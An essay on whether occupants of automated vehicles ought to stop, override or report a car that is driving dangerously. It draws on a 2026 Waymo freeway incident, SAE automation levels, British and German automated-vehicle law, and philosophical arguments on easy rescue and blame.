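# The moral responsibility of occupants to stop, override or report an unsafe automated vehicle

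## Who rides in an automated vehicle and what they can do

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Anyone inside it is an occupant, whatever their role. The moral question is whether an occupant who notices the vehicle doing something dangerous ought to stop it, take over the driving or report it, and how much blame an occupant bears who does nothing when somebody then gets hurt. The answer depends a good deal on what the occupant has available, which ranges from a full set of driving controls to just a button and a phone.

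### A ride on Highway 101

In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo robotaxi, a driverless car in a company's fleet that carries paying riders, from San Mateo toward their home in San Francisco's Mission District. The account of what happened next comes from Slade's posts and from two television interviews.

*Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) reports that the car reached a construction zone about five minutes into the trip. In a post reproduced by Guessing Headlights, Slade wrote that "a remote operator or something" came on just before the trouble began and told the couple to keep their seatbelts on. The lanes were narrowing, and when the car could not move into the next one, it drove through the cones and sped up. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade said the car accelerated for roughly 20 seconds toward what he took to be trucks, and he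 put its speed at 70 miles an hour. A highway patrol car came after them, and he heard shouts of "Stop Waymo." "You can't jump into the seat. No one was picking up," he told CBS News, adding that they could not even open the door. The car left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighborhood. He said a Waymo representative came on the line only then, remarked that it had looked stressful and asked whether they wanted to continue. They did not, and Slade took an Uber home.

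Waymo did not name an incident in its public statement. The company said that it had paused freeway rides to work "recent technical learnings" into its software, and that its cars get through construction zones safely more than 10,000 times a day, a line also printed in SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Waymo gave more detail in its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It wrote that on May 18 seven of its cars drove between cones into closed Bay Area freeway lanes. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo did not identify Slade's ride in the filing, but he posted on May 19, and The Washington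 Times (2026) reports that he was in one of the Bay Area cars. His story about the cones and the speed is probably right, since these details match the filing closely.

SFist wrote that a remote operator took over the car before it sped off, but Slade's own words could describe either a live person or a recorded announcement. Waymo did not address the point in its statement or in the filing. Slade also does not mention in either published interview whether he pressed the button for requesting that the car pull over, which makes it harder to judge what he could have done.

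The episode should be weighed against Waymo's overall record. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the company says it provides more than half a million rides a week and claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in the same article that the software keeps changing, so past mileage may be weak evidence of how safe today's cars are. In November 2026, after more cars entered a closed stretch of freeway, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

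### Who must watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). For questions of blame, the most important factor is who must watch the road while the automation is on.

PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, reprints SAE's chart of driving automation levels. In that chart, a person using driver support features at Levels 0 to 2 is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering." At Levels 3 to 5, a person is not driving while the automated driving feature is engaged, even if he sits in the driver's seat.

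Level 2 is driver assistance that steers and controls speed together. The person at the controls is a supervising driver, who must watch the road and correct the system at all times. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, says in *Levels of Automation* that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning," so the lack of an alert does not excuse a failure to intervene.

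At Level 3 the software does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away. He must still be available, in the words of NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, "to take over upon request," and his duty to drive begins with that request. If a Level 3 car enters a closed lane without alerting him, he is allowed to be looking away, unlike a driver who is supervising the software.

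A Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 vehicle needs none anywhere. Occupants of these vehicles are riders. Robotaxi riders are the familiar example, and some are minors. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, teen account holders aged 13 to 17 can ride without an adult in the Phoenix and Nashville areas.

The owner of a driverless car is also a rider when he travels in it, but his position is less settled. Newly Possible distinguishes trips on which the occupant may drive but need not from trips on which he may not drive at all. On the first kind of trip, the owner is free to take the wheel but has no obligation to watch the road. After a frightening trip, he also decides whether to take the car out again, whereas a robotaxi rider can decide only whether to ride again himself.

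Some occupants are employees whose job is to monitor the vehicle. Sataua reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. MOIA, which runs a test service in Germany, has safety drivers aboard, and its *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* asks passengers to talk to them as little as possible. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, a safety operator pressed "stop in lane" because the car did not seem to detect a delivery driver who had stopped and was backing up, according to EVwire's *Tesla robotaxi roundup* (2025). Because these employees are paid to watch, we can expect more of them than of anyone else on board.

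Newly Possible points out that the levels describe features, not whole cars, so the same person can be a supervising driver on a city street and, ten minutes later in the same car, a Level 3 user on the freeway.

### Stopping, overriding and reporting

An occupant who thinks the vehicle is unsafe can stop it, override it, or report it to the company, the police or a regulator. Overriding means taking the steering, braking or acceleration away from the automated system.

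| Occupant | Must he watch the road? | Can he stop the vehicle? | Can he override it? | Can he report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | Yes, at all times | Yes, with the brake | Yes | Yes |
| Level 3 user | No, but he must answer a request to take over | Yes, with the brake | Yes | Yes |
| Robotaxi rider | No | Only by asking the vehicle to stop | No | Yes |
| Owner riding in his own driverless car | No | By asking, or with the brake if the car has one he may use | Only if the car has controls he may use | Yes |
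| Employed test operator | Yes, as his job | Yes | Yes, if he sits at the controls | Yes, normally as part of the job |

A supervising driver who brakes decides when and how hard to do so, whereas a rider who requests a stop leaves those decisions to the automated system, which may itself be malfunctioning. If the software has not detected a construction zone, for example, the rider has little reason to trust it to choose a safe place to stop there.

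The effect of an occupant's report depends on when they make it. A call during the ride might lead remote support (company staff who can speak to riders and advise or direct the vehicle from a distance) to intervene immediately, while a complaint the next morning can only help other people.

### What a robotaxi rider can press

Operators give riders fairly consistent instructions. In *In-car features*, Waymo tells riders who want to stop to tap "Pull over" in the app or under the cabin preferences on the in-car screen. The car then looks for a safe spot. Riders can call Support at any time, but apart from the screens, seats and windows, "all other controls are off-limits." Some Waymo cars have an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, but riders may not sit in the driver's seat or touch anything that moves the car. If a rider grabs the wheel anyway, the car is designed to stop safely and alert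 Support, according to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*. Motor1's *Man Climbs Into Waymo’s Driver’s Seat* reports the company's claim that nobody can override the system from inside.

Waymo tells riders on another help page that it designed the car to recognize police sirens and lights and that the car will pull over as appropriate. Slade's account of the patrol car is hard to reconcile with that. Waymo's later software fix included a better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone, which gives his account some support.

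Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. According to the *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the rider can press a "Pull Over" button on the touchscreen or a physical STOP button between the ceiling lights. Either one requests a stop at the side of the road as soon as it is safe, which may take longer on a highway. If the danger is imminent, or if the car doesn't respond to the request, the rider can pull the door lever fully upward. This should end the trip and stop the car in its lane, although at high speed it may only start a pull-over. Tesla warns riders that ending a trip improperly can cause a crash and even death. It tells them to use "these methods" only in immediate danger, but a few lines earlier it tells them to use Pull Over when there is no immediate danger, so a frightened rider would have trouble working out which methods Tesla meant.

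According to the *Rider Manual* of Zoox, another robotaxi company, when a rider taps "Pull Over", staff speak to the riders to confirm the request, and the vehicle then stops at the earliest safe opportunity. The overhead Emergency Call Button calls Zoox Support, not 911. Zoox also asks riders to be observant and to report close calls and unexpected behavior at once, even though they have no driving task and some sit facing backward. On MOIA's vehicles, the red SOS/Stop button opens a call to the control center, and passengers who misuse it may lose their place in the test.

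These designs draw on a 2020 industry recommendation from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a program run by an SAE affiliate. It defines two features for driverless fleets (AVSC, 2020). A passenger-initiated emergency stop lets a passenger who perceives an emergency bring the vehicle to a controlled halt, after which the fleet's staff may restart it. A passenger-initiated emergency call connects the passenger to those staff, who can then reroute the vehicle or have it pull over. The consortium recommends that every such vehicle have at least one of these features, and that riders be able to tell them apart from the ordinary controls for changing a route or picking up a friend.

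The consortium reasons that passengers need some control if they are to trust the vehicle, but that this control can have unexpected results in moving traffic. According to the abstract of the best practice by AVSC (2020), the industry had no consensus on how to balance the two. The document also covers precautions against misuse. Edward Straub, the consortium's director, compared the features to the stop and call buttons in an elevator, whose passengers know that they do not control the elevator but can halt it or ask for help. The comparison describes passengers' expectations well but understates the danger, because a car that stops in a freeway lane, unlike a stopped elevator, has traffic coming up behind it.

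Because of the "or" in the recommendation, a fleet can satisfy it by offering only the call. Riders in that fleet can then stop the vehicle only if somebody answers.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People use "responsible" for at least four different things, and arguments about occupants go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it. Suppose a rider makes a stop request, the car halts in its lane, and a van hits it from behind. The rider helped cause the collision, even if stopping was the right thing to do.

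In the strict sense, "moral responsibility" means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an act, an omission or the result of either. Suppose a supervising driver watches a film on his phone, and the car hits a pedestrian he would otherwise have seen. He deserves criticism for what he did, which may not be true of the rider in the stopped car.

Responsibility can also mean a duty to act. Suppose a robotaxi knocks down a cyclist and its passenger is the only witness. The passenger didn't cause the collision and so far isn't to blame for anything, but he ought to call an ambulance, and he will be to blame if he does nothing.

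Responsibility can also mean liability, a legal obligation to pay for the harm or face punishment. Liability often follows blame, but a fleet company might have to pay for the cyclist's broken arm even though nobody at the company was careless, under a rule that makes operators liable for harm their vehicles cause.

If Slade had not ordered the car, it would not have been carrying him up Highway 101 that night. This makes him a cause of the ride, but only in a very weak sense. We can't infer anything about blame from this, and need two further ideas to assess it.

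Under the first, the control condition, a person is to blame only for what he could have influenced. By Slade's account, he could not reach the driving controls or get an answer on the phone, so he is not to blame on either count. Probably nobody outside Waymo knows whether a stop request would have changed anything. Control comes in degrees, and a person may also have had it earlier. A supervising driver who is asleep when the car crashes has no control at that moment, but he could have stayed awake or left the system off, and most of us would blame him for doing neither.

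Foreseeability is how far a person could have expected the harm before it happened. Slade wrote that he used Waymo a lot in the city, and nothing he has described gave him reason to expect what the car did on the freeway. Someone who watched his videos and then booked a freeway ride when the service resumed in the summer had more warning, but still not much, since so many of these rides end without incident. The same test applies to stopping the car. A Cybercab rider who has read Tesla's warnings knows that pulling the door lever in traffic could kill someone, and he has to weigh that against what the car is doing.

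## The view that occupants need not intervene and may do harm if they do

On one view, an occupant who is not driving has few duties. He need not watch the road, he is not to blame for a crash he had no real chance of preventing, and he may cause a crash if he grabs the controls. Philosophers made the moral case for this view before robotaxis were available to the public. British lawyers later reached much the same position, based on evidence that people are bad at monitoring machines.

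### When a duty to intervene lapses

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, assume cars that have fewer and less severe accidents than the average driver. They then ask whether the people using such cars ought to watch the road and intervene when necessary. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deaths and injuries on the road are an evil, and people have a strong moral reason to do what noticeably reduces them.
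2. If cars with a watchful human aboard crash noticeably less than cars left to themselves, the human has a duty to watch and intervene. The duty covers only dangers that he could reasonably anticipate and react to in time.
3. Once cars drive at least as safely as the average human, people typically cannot see the danger coming, stay attentive long enough to catch it, or act fast enough.
4. To blame someone for not intervening is to declare publicly that his inattention let another person be hurt or killed.
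5. It is wrong to declare this about someone who never had a real chance to prevent the harm.
6. So once people can no longer intervene effectively, a duty to intervene is morally indefensible.

They illustrate the second step with invented figures. Suppose automation cuts accidents by 15 percent and a duty to intervene cuts deaths by another 15. If 1,000 people a year would otherwise die on the roads, automation would reduce deaths to about 850, and the duty would reduce them further to 700 or about 720, depending on whether the second 15 percent is taken from the original 1,000 or the remaining 850. Saving 130 to 150 lives a year is more than enough to justify asking people to keep their eyes on the road.

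The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is an empirical claim, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call their own version of it an educated guess. They point out that accidents are hard to foresee, and harder when there is no driver who might look tired, angry or distracted. It also seems implausible that an otherwise idle person could stay focused for such a rare event. In the German data they cite, from 2005 to 2009, cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. A safer automated car might have one every 2 million kilometres or so, a distance that would take someone who covers 15,000 kilometres a year about 133 years.

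The difficulty is somewhat smaller than the figure suggests, because the figure counts only accidents that injured someone, and an automated car can run red lights or clip cones many times for each person it injures. An occupant therefore has more to notice than one event in a lifetime, and some of these events, like hitting the cones on Highway 101, are easy to notice. Still, the German data show that injury accidents are too rare for anyone to stay attentive while waiting for one.

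A driver who cannot stay alert might still be to blame for continuing the trip in that condition. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that the law could require drowsy people to pull over, perhaps with the help of technology that monitors alertness. They doubt that this would work but leave the question to future data, and they regard a duty to monitor the road as legitimate as long as it does reduce accidents.

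This matters for the supervising driver because he is in the interim stage for which they defend the duty. His car needs a human to correct it, so he cannot excuse himself by saying that watching is dull. Only the limit in the second step can excuse him. He is not to blame for missing a danger that no attentive person could have caught, though he still had to watch.

### Blame as defamation

The fifth step comes from the philosophy of criminal law. In a passage that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote, A. P. Simester and Andreas von Hirsch argue that official condemnation is subject to a "truth-constraint". When the state convicts someone, it tells him and the public that he is a culpable wrongdoer, and this must be true. If he did nothing wrong, the conviction is a kind of moral defamation and violates his right not to be falsely censured as a criminal.

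Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin extend this beyond the courts. They think that publicly accusing someone of causing a death through inattention wrongs him if he never had a chance to prevent the death, and that the wrong is especially serious when the accusation carries the authority of the state.

The constraint rules out blaming occupants merely because doing so would be useful. A government might hope that the threat of prosecution would keep people alert, or that a trial would give a grieving family somebody to hold to account. Even if it worked, convicting an occupant would still mean saying falsely that they were to blame. The constraint applies only to blame, so it leaves open who should pay for crashes. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would have users share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance.

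They also mention that a permanent duty to intervene would exclude people who cannot drive, such as the blind and many elderly or disabled people. These people have the most to gain from a car that needs no driver.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Section 46 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines the "user-in-charge" as a person who is in a vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised automated feature is engaged. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

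Immunity applies only in cars that pass the self-driving test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which requires a vehicle to be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally". The Act's safety principles also aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a commentary by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers. This is a higher standard than Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified. A Level 2 car does not pass the section 1 test, so its supervising driver gets no immunity. Section 46 was also not yet in force when the Act received Royal Assent.

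The immunity follows a recommendation in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that advise on law reform in Britain. The report's main reason is close to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's third step. People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it, and once their minds have wandered from the road they can do little about an imminent collision. Someone who is allowed to look away cannot fairly be held responsible for what he fails to notice. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that responded to the consultation, added that without the immunity users would feel obliged to keep watching for fear of prosecution, which would undermine one of the reasons for automating the driving.

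Other authorities expect more of the person at the controls. SAE expects a Level 3 user to respond to an evident failure such as a burst tyre, even without a takeover request. German law requires a driver to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for automated driving no longer hold. French law requires a driver to respond to emergency vehicles and to police orders to stop, and an Australian government body has recommended something similar. A French driver in a Level 3 car would have had to take over in response to the patrol car that chased Slade, whereas a British user-in-charge could lawfully have let the software handle it.

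The Law Commissions rejected all of these exceptions. Even fully engaged drivers often handle a blowout badly, typically by panicking and braking hard. In the United States, 612 people died in incidents involving blowouts in 2019. A person who has a hearing impairment or is playing loud music may never hear a siren. The Commissions also suspected that such lists reflect the software's limits, with little thought for what an inattentive person can do, and that they could be used to blame users for the system's failures.

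The immunity has limits of its own. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge can lose it in these situations:

- The car has issued a transition demand, which is a request to take over, and the time for responding has run out. From then on he answers for the driving even if he never touches the wheel.
- He gets out and leaves the car stopped or parked where it should not be.
- The car enters a road or area without payment of the toll or charge.
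- He has deliberately tampered with the car's equipment so that the automated feature runs outside its authorised conditions, or he knows that someone else has.

An occupant who relies on the immunity in court must prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the time for taking over had not run out. The Law Commissions recommended making it an offence to sleep at the controls, at least at first, because a sleeping person may miss a request to take over.

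A separate offence covers using a car in a dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if somebody dies. The test is whether the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user at the moment they engaged the automated feature, so a danger that becomes obvious only later falls outside the offence. An owner who has seen their car drive through a row of cones and uses the same feature again the next morning may be at greater risk of conviction. Much would depend on whether a court accepted faulty software as part of the vehicle's "state".

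The user-in-charge may still choose to take over, and the Law Commissions wanted to protect him if he did. They imagined a user who takes over after the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and who then either cannot avoid a collision or is caught driving in the wrong direction. They first proposed a defence for cases where a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence. Several respondents thought this too strict, since someone who looks up to find a collision seconds away will do worse than a driver who has been watching the road. The Commissions agreed, and the test in the Act is whether his driving after the takeover fell below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

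The British immunity covers some cases that the moral argument behind it does not. Suppose a user-in-charge looks up, sees the car heading for a cyclist, has time to brake, and does nothing because the car has not asked him to take over. On a plain reading of section 47, he commits no driving offence. But he had a real chance to prevent the harm, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument does not excuse him from moral blame. The Law Commissions had good reasons to prefer a clear rule to a case-by-case inquiry into who had noticed what, but a clear rule in criminal law will sometimes excuse people who behaved badly.

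### Riders where no user is in charge

A robotaxi rider is not a user-in-charge, because he is not in a position to control the car. The Law Commissions describe everyone aboard a vehicle as "mere passengers" when it is using an automated feature that needs nobody at the controls. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that such a vehicle may carry passengers or freight or travel empty, but a licensed operator must oversee it.

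Oversight includes advising the car when it is stuck, managing emergencies and dealing with the police. The Law Commissions take an example of remote assistance from SAE, in which a car meets unannounced road works and a remote human gives it a new path around them. Slade's car needed roughly this kind of help. Respondents to the Commissions' consultation thought it essential that passengers be able to talk to a person.

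The operator does not take on a driver's criminal liability either. If the car drives in a way that would be criminal for a human, the Law Commissions propose that the regulator resolve the matter with the company that put the car forward for authorisation, with an emphasis on learning from what happened.

These rules also apply to an owner who rides in his own driverless car, which must have a licensed operator too. Under section 53 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who uses a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight commits an offence, unless he did not know this and could not reasonably have known it. The owner's main responsibility is to make sure that somebody competent is overseeing the trip.

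Asking so little of riders is reasonable only if someone else is overseeing the vehicle. Slade said that no one was picking up. A rider in that position still has no duty to drive, but he may be the only person who knows that anything is wrong.

### The case for holding back

A stronger claim is that occupants should not intervene, because they are likely to make things worse. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin briefly raise this possibility. People can cause accidents by overriding a system that was about to do the right thing, and as the cars improve, interventions may cause more accidents than they prevent. If the car seldom errs, most of the moments that alarm an occupant will be false alarms, and swerving or braking hard in response creates a new danger.

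The Law Commissions recommended safeguards in vehicle design after respondents worried that users might intervene unnecessarily or without enough thought. The measures they discuss include requiring a minimum force on the steering wheel before the user can take control, and sensors that check whether the user is looking at the road. These measures should prevent accidental takeovers, such as when an elbow knocks the wheel, but they will do less to stop an attentive person who deliberately takes over when they shouldn't.

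In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots*, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard (2017) argue more broadly that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once the cars pose less risk to third parties. A human driver would then be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot, a machine we would never allow on the road because it crashed so often. They also expect systems that depend on human supervision to be dangerous when ordinary people use them. If people should not drive once machines do it better, an occupant would need a strong justification for taking the wheel mid-trip.

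Whether automated vehicles drive better than humans depends on the vehicle. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, which found that Waymo's cars were in about 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers last year. This is better evidence than Waymo's own claim of 94 percent fewer accidents with serious injuries, because Waymo did not produce it. But Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, according to the same article, so Waymo's record was not a reason for riders there to trust a Tesla.

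Crash counts can also miss harm. Engadget reports that TechCrunch used data from the US workplace-safety agency to show that Waymo and Zoox vehicles injured dozens of test drivers last year. The injuries included sprains and whiplash from sudden stops. The data are incomplete, but a car that brakes for debris that isn't there can hurt the person inside without hitting anything, so the injury may never appear in a count of crashes.

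These figures also cannot show that riders should stay passive, because Waymo's riders can ask the car to pull over and can call a human. The figures already include any good or harm that riders did by using those options. They may still show that Waymo's cars drive better than people do.

The driver in a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, is accused of overriding the car's system with the accelerator. Chen (2026), in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*, reports that the victim was in her home and that NHTSA is investigating. Even if the allegation is true, this override made the car go faster, so the case is very little help in deciding whether an occupant should brake when a car is heading for a barrier.

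### Average safety and a car that is visibly going wrong

Sparrow and Howard compare average crash rates, which are a good guide to whether to get into the car but a much worse guide to what to do once it is misbehaving. Nearly all of the kilometres behind a low crash rate are uneventful, and a car speeding between cones into a closed freeway lane is in a rare and far more dangerous situation. Air travellers know that flying is very safe, but they still tell the crew if they smell smoke. Software errors also tend to repeat, as they did in seven Waymo cars on May 18.

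Defenders of holding back can argue that occupants are poor judges of when something is wrong with a car, which is a fair point about mild oddities. Engadget advises riders to watch for swerving, unreasonable speed and broken traffic laws, but also lists needlessly complicated routes, missed stops and display glitches as possible signs of trouble. A rider who stopped the car every time it took a strange turn would cause a lot of disruption and add very little safety, and the car may have braked for something the rider has not seen. The argument is much less convincing when a patrol car is chasing the vehicle and people are shouting at it to stop.

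The arguments for passivity also mostly concern taking over the driving. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that a person will not notice or react in time, or will seize control when nothing is wrong. A rider who presses "Pull over" does not need a driver's reflexes, and one who calls remote support does not need to know how to get around a construction zone. Neither needs to have kept watch over two million kilometres of driving. The Law Commissions make a related point about requests to take over, using SAE's example that a person can become aware of a fire alarm without having monitored it.

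The Law Commissions do not excuse occupants from everything. When the carmakers' trade body asked about a small fire inside the vehicle, they accepted that the user-in-charge and the other passengers should respond appropriately, since putting out a fire is not part of driving. They would also have the user-in-charge exchange details after an accident and report it to the police, as long as he knows it happened.

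The harm a mistake can do also depends on the action. A mistaken grab for the wheel at 70 miles an hour can kill someone. A mistaken stop request usually just delays the rider, though on a freeway the consequences may be worse, and a mistaken call wastes a few minutes of a staff member's time. The risk of needless overrides is therefore a strong argument against steering but a very weak one against calling. Suppose a rider sees the car heading for a road crew and keeps filming instead of pressing the working call button above his head. It would be quite fair to say that he should have pressed it, though unfair to say that he caused the crash.

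## The view that an occupant who can stop the vehicle must

The main reason for thinking that an occupant who can stop a dangerous vehicle must do so is what philosophers call the duty of easy rescue. A rider who keeps filming while his car heads for a road crew seems to fail in this duty, even though he has no driving task and so cannot be faulted for bad driving. He would have the same duty to someone drowning in a river or trapped in a burning building. A supervising driver has a second reason to stop the vehicle, because he has taken on the job of watching.

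### Easy rescue

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but hardly anyone thinks this excuses him from saving the child. He draws from the case the general principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to. He also defends a more demanding version, on which we must help until we would be giving up something of comparable importance. Most of the controversy is about Singer's use of the principle to support large gifts to famine relief, but the argument about occupants relies only on the pond case.

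T. M. Scanlon defends a similar principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if other people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A drowning person could reasonably reject a principle that let passers-by leave him in the water to keep their shoes dry, because he stands to lose far more than they do. Scanlon concludes that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when the sacrifice is slight, or even moderate.

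It doesn't matter on either account who created the danger. A rider cannot excuse himself by saying that the company's software is at fault, any more than a passer-by can say that he didn't push the child in. Singer also denies that the presence of other people who could help weakens the duty. However, a rider who knows that remote support is already stopping the car doesn't need to intervene, while one who just assumes that somebody must be watching risks other people's lives.

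The duty of rescue begins only once someone has noticed the danger, so a rider who reads a novel for the whole trip and never looks up has not failed in it. Because it doesn't require riders to watch for danger, it doesn't bring back the permanent duty to monitor that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject for cars that drive safely.

Even a small chance of serious harm is enough to require a stop request if stopping would only inconvenience the rider. A stop usually delays the rider by a few minutes, although it can also leave him somewhere he doesn't want to be. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* includes Waymo's reply to two unhappy riders that they had pressed "pull over" and the car had stopped beside a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. Suppose a rider thinks there is one chance in 100 that the car will hit someone if it carries on, and that a stop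 request would prevent half of those collisions. Pressing the button removes a 1-in-200 chance of a serious injury, which easily justifies the delay. But if the car would halt in a live freeway lane, with a 1-in-200 chance that someone rams it, stopping no longer reduces the overall risk. The rider then has no duty to press the button, though he should still call.

An occupant also need not accept every danger to himself. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, discusses this problem for the vehicle rather than the occupant. In his example, a distracted driver approaches an automated car from behind at 30 miles an hour. The car could move into the next lane, but the distracted driver might then continue through a crosswalk and hit a pedestrian. A car programmed to minimize total harm would stay and take the impact, which would probably give its passenger whiplash. It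 would also stay if the impact were going to leave the passenger quadriplegic, and Goodall expects most people to find that unacceptable. Scanlon's principle does not require it either, since paralysis is far more than a moderate sacrifice. A rider who stops a car that is about to hit someone may have to accept a delay and perhaps a sore neck, but not a serious risk of a crippling injury.

### What the duty asks of different occupants

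On this view, a supervising driver who sees a danger and has time to slow down must do so, because the brake is under his foot and using it requires almost no sacrifice. Braking requires just as little of a British user-in-charge, so he must brake too, whatever immunity the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives him.

A sober adult rider should press the stop button, call for help, or both. He should press the button first when seconds matter, since a call helps only if somebody answers and understands. The duty is to prevent harm, so it gives him no reason to climb into the driver's seat of a Waymo when he has no idea what the car will do next. It also gives him some reason to find the stop button before he needs it. "Duty" may be too strong a word for this, but looking takes ten seconds and could save time in an emergency.

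Children can have the duty as soon as they understand the situation. A 15-year-old riding alone can see that the car is about to hit somebody and press a button as well as an adult can. A seven-year-old may notice only that the ride is bumpy, or may press the button because it is red. We should expect very little of him and more of the adults who let him travel alone.

A sleeping rider has no duty to act because he has noticed nothing. We can blame a driver for falling asleep, but not a rider, because nobody asked the rider to stay awake. The same reasoning applies to drunk riders. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash he was too drunk to avoid, since he should not have been driving drunk, but we want drunk people to take robotaxis. A drunk rider who is awake enough to see the danger and find the button ought to press it, but if he fumbles or misjudges the situation, he has made no earlier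 mistake that we can blame him for.

An owner who rides home drunk in his own driverless car is in much the same position, except that the car may have a steering wheel. He can ask the car to stop, but he should be very reluctant to take over driving, because he could easily be more dangerous than the fault he is trying to correct.

### The driver who has agreed to watch

The common law demands much less of bystanders than Singer or Scanlon do. Goodall explains that in the United States a bystander generally has no legal duty to help a stranger, even when helping would require no sacrifice. The exceptions are people who have contracted to rescue others, such as lifeguards; people in a special relationship with the victim, such as parents; people who caused the predicament; and people under a special legal requirement, such as a duty to report. Someone who begins a rescue must carry on with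 it, which gives bystanders a reason not to start. Many countries in Europe and Latin America do punish a failure to give aid.

A supervising driver who turns on driver assistance takes on a job like a lifeguard's. A swimmer has to help only if he happens to see someone in trouble, but a lifeguard has to keep watch and stay fit to do so. If he falls asleep and a child drowns, the lifeguard cannot excuse himself by saying he saw nothing. The driver is also partly responsible for the predicament, since he decided to let the software drive.

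One might object that people can only accept a job they understand. Tesla calls its Level 2 system Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to Digital Trends (2026), when someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using it, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Drivers who believed him might think they had agreed to do less than the law requires. That may excuse glancing at a message on an empty road, but it does not excuse sleeping.

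Germany has written an intermediate version of the role into law, for cars that let the driver look away but still need him to be available. The text is in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act, to which parliament added rules on automated driving in 2017. Under section 1b(1), the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls while the automated function is driving, but must stay ready enough to notice things that he can meet his duty to take over at any time. Section 1b(2) sets out that duty. In English, the driver must retake control without delay:

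- when the system asks him to; or
- when he recognizes, "or on the basis of obvious circumstances must recognize", that the conditions for using the function as intended are no longer met.

The words "must recognize" take the German rule further than the duty of easy rescue, because a driver can break it without having noticed anything, if the circumstances were obvious enough that he should have. But the rule applies only when the conditions for proper use have lapsed, so it may not cover a car that makes a dangerous mistake on a clear day, on a road it was designed for. A court could decide that a visibly malfunctioning system is never in proper use, but the text doesn't settle this. The law firm Pinsent Masons expected the courts to work out what counts as obvious and how quickly a driver has to react.

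For cars that need no driver, the Act lets occupants stop the car but does not require them to. Under Section 1e, occupants must be able to deactivate the automated driving at any time, and the car must then stop itself in as safe a place as possible. Section 1f lists duties for the car's keeper, its maker and its technical supervisor, a person who can shut the automation down from outside and approve maneuvers, but none for occupants. When the car makes such a stop, the technical supervisor must contact the occupants without delay.

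### A sleeping driver near Fairfield

The rescue duty and the watching duty can differ widely, as a crash in October 2026 shows. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* gives the California Highway Patrol (CHP) account. Late on October 13, officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with flares and cones while they investigated a fatal collision. A Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The Tesla's driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on.

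Investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active at impact, according to Digital Trends. The evidence that it was active is so far mainly the driver's statement, which investigators could check against the car's data logs. The CHP had not released the model or software version. Hindustan Times' *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep* reported that the authorities had not announced any charges.

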